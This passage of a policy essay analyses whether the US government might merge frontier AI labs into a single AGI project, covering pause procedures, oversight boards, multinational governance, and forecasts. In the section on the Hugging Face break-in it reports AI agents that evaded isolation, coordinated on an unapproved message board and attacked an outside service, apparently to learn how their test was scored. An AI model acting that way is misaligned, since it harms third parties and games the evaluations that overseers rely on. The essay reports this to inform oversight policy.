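Most of this is an objection to racing, so it also applies to several private labs. Barnett and Scher concede that merging the labs might make it easier to halt later, since the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. The project could then switch to designing technology for enforcing a halt in other countries. So a single project might be safer than several labs if it were willing to stop, but its founders would probably have created it to win the race.

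### Rules for stopping

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design a project that *could* stop. She takes no position on whether the government should merge the labs. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features for a project that already exists:

1. Rules for reporting dangerous capabilities to the leadership, with protection for whistleblowers.
2. Procedures for pausing training.
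3. A board whose decisions are binding.
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of a catastrophe.
5. An intelligence office that tracks rival countries and plans for crises.
6. Research into ways of checking that countries are obeying an AI treaty.
7. Limits on letting AI do the project's research.

Several of these depend on keeping jobs separate. The people estimating the risks wouldn't manage them, and the intelligence office wouldn't answer to the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She wants to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project's mistake about Germany.

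If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up, so she wants a hard cap on how much AI speeds up research.

#### Who could pause training

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. It would work roughly like this:

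1. An employee sees something alarming, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment.
2. The employee tells a designated senior colleague, who halts the run. Senior staff take turns in this job, and whoever is doing it stays away from the model so that it can't manipulate them.
3. Within an hour, the employee sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams.
4. If they find the threat credible, they pass it to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
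5. If nobody has resolved the problem by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

The president could also order a halt at any time, for example during a crisis with China. The order would go through the same designated colleague, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks and a remote switch wouldn't work.

A saboteur could abuse a rule that lets everyone stop the work, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require approval from someone more senior for any pause longer than an hour. She also considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but this might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

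#### What the board could forbid

Congress would create the board by law and give it authority to approve or reject the project's most important technical steps. Its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks. For each frontier model, the project would need the board's permission at these points:

- before the main stage of training, called pre-training
- after pre-training, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves
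- before staff use the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough. Reporting that they had found no problems wouldn't be enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. To limit its own power, the board would judge only technical safety, and elected leaders would decide what to do with the finished AI.

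There are precedents for such a board, but most are weaker. The committee that advised on atomic policy in 1945 had no binding authority, and the physicists on its panel weren't full members. A board set up in 1988 oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, but the Energy Department can reject its recommendations. The nearest equivalent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding rules for reactors.

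These rules would probably delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. If the board applied her standard honestly, it would have to refuse permission, perhaps for years. This makes her proposal more credible as a safety plan, but less attractive to a government that wants AGI quickly.

### What would enforce the rules?

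Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would make a single project obey its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as largely outside her subject, but she does want plans for responding to an attempted coup inside the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Those plans wouldn't help if the president, who commands the military, was behind the coup.

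The board's legal authority can be a weak defence against a president. In June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, years before Hanson's term was due to end. A president who could do the same to the AI board could replace anyone who voted for a pause. Courts might eventually intervene, but a secret project could finish training before a judge learned about the dispute.

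Congress could restrain the project by refusing to fund it, and employees could restrain it by refusing to work. Both threats are serious while the project needs money and people. They would weaken if the project succeeded in building AI that could earn large sums or do the employees' jobs.

Competition between several labs is a safeguard that is hard for a government to cancel. If one lab behaves badly, the others benefit from exposing it and attracting its customers, without any official ordering them to. Hadshar and Davidson make a similar argument about access to AI. A single project could break a promise to let outside companies use its models and still survive, whereas a lab that stopped selling its models would lose business to competitors. This protection could end if one lab pulled far ahead of the others.

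A reliable safeguard would therefore have to rely on something the project continued to need and couldn't easily take by force.

### Between one project and many

One compromise would centralise only the most expensive and dangerous stage. A public body would do the pre-training and safety testing. It would then have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which the companies would adapt and sell. Hadshar and Davidson suggest this as a way to minimise a central project's power.

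If one public body did all the country's largest training runs, the country could pause them with a single decision. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and experts at several companies would examine the models. To reduce the risk of theft, the companies could adapt the models inside the public body's data centres without taking the weights away.

However, every company would depend on the public body. It could delay access, favour one company or keep the best model for the government. Some companies might remove safeguards while adapting a model, so the public body would also have to test the final versions. Hadshar and Davidson suggest further limits, such as forbidding the central project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. Those limits would be useful, but a powerful project might ignore them too.

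Another option is to keep several labs and require each to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable AI. This would slow the domestic race and preserve independent rivals. But it wouldn't combine the labs' chips, so it would appeal less to people who want to reach AGI quickly.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes staying closer to the present system. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, with shareholders from many countries and protection against expropriation. Foreigners would share in the profits, which might make them less hostile. This arrangement would be quick to set up because private labs already exist. However, owning shares in a company doesn't give a foreign government much control over what it builds.

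### A project with several countries

A multinational project could give other governments a way to restrain the US government. Belfield favours a partnership of allied governments and companies that would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. He thinks this would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a purely national project.

The most detailed model is in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. It is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries. A private American company, COMSAT, managed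 the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

The United States began with about 60% of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For important decisions it needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. This didn't slow the project much. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969.

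Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement for AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone, and the other founders would together have 15%. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the aim is to give allies real influence over a few major decisions and leave daily management to the Americans.

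Votes alone wouldn't stop an American president from seizing the project, so the proposal adds physical safeguards:

- Half of the computing power would be outside the United States.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.
- The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key information among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

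This is the most direct answer to the enforcement problem, because the allies wouldn't have to rely on an American court or Congress. But chips normally need usable weights to run a model, so a government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the weights. The shutdown switches would also give spies and saboteurs nine governments to target, and the United States might refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its data centres. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests a milder alternative in which each country could destroy only its own chips.

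A multinational project would also be more bureaucratic than a national one, and more people would have to keep its secrets. The proposal's author has become less keen on the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

Intelsat's later history is both encouraging and worrying. The founders had agreed to renegotiate, and in 1973 the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes. COMSAT later lost its management role. The Americans gave up control of a valuable technology because they had promised to and still wanted other countries' cooperation.

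The draft AGI treaty also postpones the permanent arrangements, with a deadline of five years after the project develops AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the United States might need its allies much less. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that the chip industry can't do without, which gives their governments considerable leverage before AGI exists. Those governments would be wise to settle the permanent terms while they still have that leverage.

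## What would make a single project more or less likely?

Four things would have to be true before the US government merged the country's frontier labs:

1. Officials believe that AGI will decide which country is most powerful.
2. They believe that lighter control over separate labs won't be enough.
3. They have the legal authority and the practical ability to merge the labs.
4. They act before somebody else builds AGI.

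A single project requires all four of these conditions, so its probability is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions above it hold. This table uses invented numbers to compare a calm period with the months after a severe shock, such as a war or the theft of a frontier model.

| Condition | Calm period | After a severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes look decisive | 50% | 90% |
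| Lighter control looks inadequate | 20% | 70% |
| Officials can merge the labs | 30% | 80% |
| They act in time | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 1.5% | 30% |

If there is a 20% chance of such a shock before AGI arrives, the overall probability of a single project is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1.5%, or about 7%. Multiplying the average value of each row, as if the four conditions were independent, would give less than 4%. That estimate is too low because one event can frighten officials, discredit the existing rules and persuade Congress to pass a law.

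Some of the conditions also work against each other. Rapid AI progress makes the stakes look higher but leaves less time to act. The government moves fastest when it uses powers it already has, but those powers don't let it merge labs against their will.

The experts and forecasters in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop had doubts about all four conditions. Four of the 11 thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought the AI system might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system that a company had already finished. One doubted that the system's abilities would get officials' attention, and another doubted that officials would spend enough to compete with the companies.

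In December 2026, the hardest condition to meet is probably that officials believe lighter control isn't enough. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, gives one reason they might never believe this. AGI could turn out to be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of organisations combine with their own tools and information to make different products. The essay points out that, with most military technologies, a government can keep a weapon secret without controlling every industry that supplies its parts. This argument is good if the danger comes from what the armed forces build with AGI, but weaker if the general-purpose model is itself the weapon.

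### Which shocks would matter?

A confirmed theft of a frontier model would greatly weaken the case for lighter control. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs is fairly likely to be a major factor in the government's decision. But a merger could protect only the next model, because China would already have the stolen one. If the thieves had got into just one lab, moving its most sensitive work to a government site would be quicker than merging the lab with its rivals. Thefts from several labs would make a stronger case for a merger.

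After an attack that used AI, such as a homemade virus or a long power cut, officials would probably try to control who can use powerful models. The case for a single project would depend partly on which model the attackers had used. If they had downloaded a Chinese one, merging the American labs wouldn't have stopped them. If an American company had released the model despite government warnings, many people would want to take such decisions away from companies.

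An AI that escaped human control and did serious damage could make a single project more or less likely. Officials might want a single, better-run project if they blamed one careless lab. But if they decided that nobody knew how to control such a system, they would have more reason to stop everyone from building one, including the government.

War over Taiwan seems the most likely route to a single project. The supply of new advanced chips might collapse, which would make combining the existing ones much more valuable. The president would have a better case for rationing chips under the Defense Production Act, and Congress would be more willing to pass new laws. But the armed forces might need the chips to run existing models rather than to train a new one. Wartime control might also be temporary, as it was for railways and radio.

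A Chinese breakthrough would create pressure to respond quickly, as Sputnik did. The United States responded to Sputnik with a single moon programme that relied on thousands of separate contractors. A country that has just fallen behind has a strong reason to pool its chips, but that is also when losing several months to reorganisation would do the most harm.

Recursive self-improvement might not produce a single moment of alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing very fast since roughly that summer. Outsiders could easily miss a further speed-up inside a lab. If officials noticed only after one company had pulled far ahead, they might take control of that company and see no need to merge the others. The country would then have only one project that mattered, without anyone having planned it.

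#### If a lab runs out of money

A financial collapse would make nationalisation much cheaper, because the compensation the Constitution requires is usually market value. Schneier and Sanders want the government to be ready to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them, and to split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, and local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Investors and executives would get no large payout, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

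This wouldn't be an AGI project. Schneier and Sanders call AGI a "fanciful and anti-social goal" and want the public labs to make AI more useful to people. The pay cut would also drive away many of the researchers that a race to AGI would need. A different administration could use the same bankruptcy to start a security programme, or let Google buy the remains, which would reduce the number of labs without creating a government project.

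Investors' confidence can change quickly, but Anthropic is a long way from bankruptcy. The technology commentator Michael Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that its shares dipped below their $83 offer price in late November but were trading at $98.85 on the 30th.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Washington faced a small version of one of these shocks. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. During the test they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying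 mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

This is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted. He expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI to change officials' minds, and one of his examples was a system that hacked critical infrastructure by itself. Hugging Face is less critical than a power grid, but hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on it that no person had ordered.

The political response was mild. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, a group of House Democrats demanded explanations from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also tried to break into outside services, and called for hearings. The Democrats were in the minority and couldn't schedule hearings themselves. The White House accord in September included a voluntary promise to prevent such intrusions. The toughest response came from California. The Los Angeles Times' *California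 sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The federal government did not publicly issue an order like the one against Anthropic's Fable 5.

Oddly, a reported jailbreak led to a federal order within about a day, while an actual break-in led to a promise two months later. One likely reason is that the Commerce Department could describe the risk in the Fable case as foreign access to a sensitive product, which fell under a power it already had. It had no equally convenient power over a badly isolated test. If that's right, officials' response depends at least as much on the powers available to them as on the size of the danger.

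The break-in is limited evidence of how officials would respond to a bigger shock. It did little visible damage, and officials still had many milder measures to try, because even safety testing was voluntary. If something similar happened after Congress had made strict testing compulsory, they would have to consider something more drastic.

### Who wants public ownership?

The loudest calls for public ownership are mostly about money and accountability. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each big AI company. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* described a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. According to Lichtenberg, President Trump told reporters that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing".

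The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. When readers thought he was proposing a rescue, he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", though the Fifth Amendment would require more compensation than that. Ackerman shares Aschenbrenner's fear of private people commanding a superweapon, but he is also alarmed that the companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State, so he would be unlikely to support a secret project under the Pentagon.

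A merger into a single project would probably need political support from both people who favour public ownership and those most worried about China. Many in the first group distrust the security agencies, and many in the second distrust public ownership, so only a serious shock seems likely to bring them together.

Government stakes in the labs could still make a merger easier later. If the government owned half the voting shares in several labs, it could supply most of the shareholder votes needed to approve a merger without first compelling anyone. Boards might still resist, and antitrust agencies would still have to allow the deal. Non-voting shares would bring in money but wouldn't give the government this influence.

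#### The opposition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all of these proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which covers equity stakes and profit-sharing. (Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalisation" more broadly, to include regulation.) Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that people find out through competition. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

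His argument is strong against a project that has to discover something new, but less relevant if the best method is already known and the remaining problem is keeping it from China.

Even much milder government control has powerful opponents. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's latest proposals for regulating frontier labs as "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. An administration that listens to Sacks is unlikely to merge the labs in normal times.

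#### Labs, employees and voters

The heads of the labs want more government involvement than they did a few years ago, but no head of a leading lab is publicly asking for a merger. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in September. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei runs the company that is winning.

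On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government project would need many such employees. They might join one that could pause, but joining one designed to win a race would contradict what they signed.

Voters are uneasy about AI too. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll was headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That unease helps politicians who want AI rules, and it gives them little reason to spend billions on reaching AGI sooner.

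#### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas. These could force labs to reveal thefts or accidents the public doesn't know about, which might produce a shock. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

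Divided government makes a merger law less likely, at least until the 2028 election. Democrats would have to give a president they distrust control over what might be the world's most powerful technology, and Trump would have to sign a law that limited him enough to win their votes. Licensing or compulsory testing is easier to agree on because it wouldn't give either party control of the technology.

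### Amodei's plan: a substitute or a preparation?

The most developed alternative to a single project is Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wants Congress to require frontier labs to assess risks and accept outside testing. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs, and the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

The most unusual proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a lab built a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

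The length of the wait matters a lot. Suppose that training and testing a new model takes three months, and that each model needs the previous one's help from the start. With no wait, a lab could produce four generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about three and a half, and a 90-day wait to two. These illustrative numbers suggest that Anthropic's own limit would slow a fast-moving lab only slightly, whereas the legal limit might halve its pace.

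If the plan worked, it would remove some of the best reasons for a merger. A lab could be careful without falling behind its American rivals, because they would face the same delays. Officials would know what was happening inside each lab and could stop a dangerous training run without owning the lab.

But the plan would also give the government much of what a single project needs: staff who understand frontier training and a legal power to stop it. The government would then have much of the control over training that is part of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a government-led project, although it still wouldn't acquire the model. In a crisis, Congress would have less to add to create a single project. Officials could also argue that they had tried lighter control and it had failed.

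The plan's weak point is competition with China. If the American lead is six to nine months, two 90-day waits could use up most of it. Officials could then drop the waits, negotiate similar ones with China, or merge the labs to recover the lost time. Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China all year, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), so the industry won't present a united position to Congress.

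The plan would probably make a single project less likely in calm years but easier to set up after a disaster. It may not become law. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) writes that the plan has met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### How have earlier predictions done?

Several of Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions now have dates close enough to check. He expected the mood in Washington to become sombre "around 26/27 or so". That was roughly right, since the administration went from leaving the labs alone to pulling two models off the market and creating a task force under the director of national intelligence. He also expected two or three leading labs, and the United States has about three.

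He has been wrong so far about how officials would act on their fear. He thought Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that the labs would "voluntarily" merge. The labs have made voluntary promises to the government, but they remain competitors, and private investors are paying for the chips. He expected the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". The earliest of those dates has almost arrived with no sign of the project, but the prediction could still come true by the end of 2028.

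*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes how Aschenbrenner made his technical forecasts by extrapolating trends in computing power and algorithms. No comparable trend exists for what Congress will do, so his technical forecasts are not a good reason to trust his political one.

The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted that in 2027 the government would have a close partnership with the leading American developer and control important decisions about both training and release. By December 2026, the government had influenced releases but not training, and it had no close partnership with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted. The prediction still has about a year to come true.

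Cheng and Katzke have the best record. They expected the government to add one form of control after another and leave the labs private, which is what has happened. They also predicted that the government wouldn't slow American AI without an agreement that included China. That has mostly held, although officials did delay the release of individual models. But their forecast was easier to get right because they set no deadline and allowed for many outcomes. Even if a sudden merger were coming, their forecast would look right for years until it happened, so their success so far is weak evidence about what would happen in a war.

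### What forecasters expect

Most numerical forecasts cover something broader than a single project. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' estimates, has the question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which also covers AI projects and runs until 2029. Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a similar question, and Octagon AI reports the price. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is a play-money market on Manifold about Aschenbrenner's prediction.

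| What the question asks | Estimate | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the first AI to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the US by the end of 2035, does a government-led project build and acquire it? | 34% | 2025 | Anderson-Samways and Delaney |
| Does the federal government gain control of an American AI company or project by the end of 2028? | 20%, later 23% | November 2025, June 2026 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
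| Does it take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030? | 40% | June 2026 | Kalshi, from Octagon AI |
| Is the group that develops the first AGI part of a government project? | 11% | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| When, if ever, does a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI begin? | Median November 2027 | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| Does Aschenbrenner's project exist before 2029? | 35% | January 2025 | Manifold |
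| Does the government "functionally seize control" of Anthropic by the end of 2027? | 14% | April 2026 | Manifold |
| Has the US or China created a public AI "Manhattan Project" by 2027? By 2030? | 42%, 77% | April 2026 | Manifold |

The highest figure, 77%, comes from the loosest question, which either country could satisfy with a $10 billion government investment in one AI project, even if every private lab carried on. Only about seven people had traded on it. The 35% for Aschenbrenner's project looks far too high, because that question requires at least 200 researchers at a secure site and a trillion dollars of spending on compute before 2029.

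The Kalshi price isn't very reliable either. People had traded only 419 contracts, and in April the price fell from 43% to 34% and returned to 43% two days later, for no known reason. Metaculus had more forecasters, but they disagreed widely. In July 2025 their median date for a project like Manhattan or Apollo was June 2027, with the middle half of the probability running from October 2025 to November 2031. In the roughly three months to October, the median date moved five months further into the future.

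Forecasters may also have paid too much attention to formal powers. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Ten months later, the Commerce Department took a model off the market even though it had no formal veto.

#### The expert workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's estimate of 34% deserves the most weight, because it came from a structured discussion with a precise question. The professional forecasters averaged 28%, and the policy experts averaged 40%.

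The workshop participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, which the researchers had sorted into five groups. The government led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, and 40% of general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of AI breakthroughs. Weighting the groups equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a wide range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates partly because of this data but still ended far below 59%.

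A single government AGI project is probably less likely than the share of past megaprojects led by governments would suggest. Governments led most of those projects because few companies could pay for them, but investors are already funding frontier AI, which is itself a megaproject. The data on past AI breakthroughs seems more relevant, but it includes many systems that nobody thought important to national security.

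The 34% is a poor estimate for a *single* project because it includes a project in one company or government laboratory while other labs carry on. Only the consortium, at 14%, necessarily combines labs, and a deal between two labs would count as a consortium even if a third stayed out. So the workshop's answers imply a much lower probability that one project would replace all the others before the tenfold speed-up. They give little information about a takeover after the speed-up, which several participants thought more likely.

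### Signs to watch

Speeches about a new Manhattan Project are weak evidence that a single project is coming, since American officials have been making them for years without merging any AI efforts. A bigger budget for the Genesis Mission would also be weak evidence, because Genesis works with many companies. A change in who can train a frontier model would be better evidence.

These would make a single project more likely:

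- The government formally finds that AI chips are scarce and essential to defence, and starts deciding which labs get them.
- Two or more labs sign a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act to train a model together.
- Congress considers a bill that would ban private training above a certain size or transfer large models to a public body.
- Senior researchers from different labs start moving to one secure site, or the government makes them get security clearances. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave a 36% chance of compulsory clearances for research leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028.
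- Officials confirm that a foreign state has stolen frontier weights from more than one lab.
- The Super Intelligence Force, whose 120-day review ends in February 2027, recommends a joint development programme instead of more testing.
- The government acquires voting shares in several labs.
- China merges its own leading labs, or blockades Taiwan.

These would make it less likely:

- Congress passes a law like the one Amodei wants, and it survives a serious accident without calls to replace it.
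- The government opens highly secure data centres that several competing labs can use.
- The Pentagon settles with Anthropic and keeps buying from its rivals.
- Courts narrow the government's power over chips or models.
- The United States and China agree on limits that each can check.
- A new company reaches the frontier, so that there are more labs to merge.
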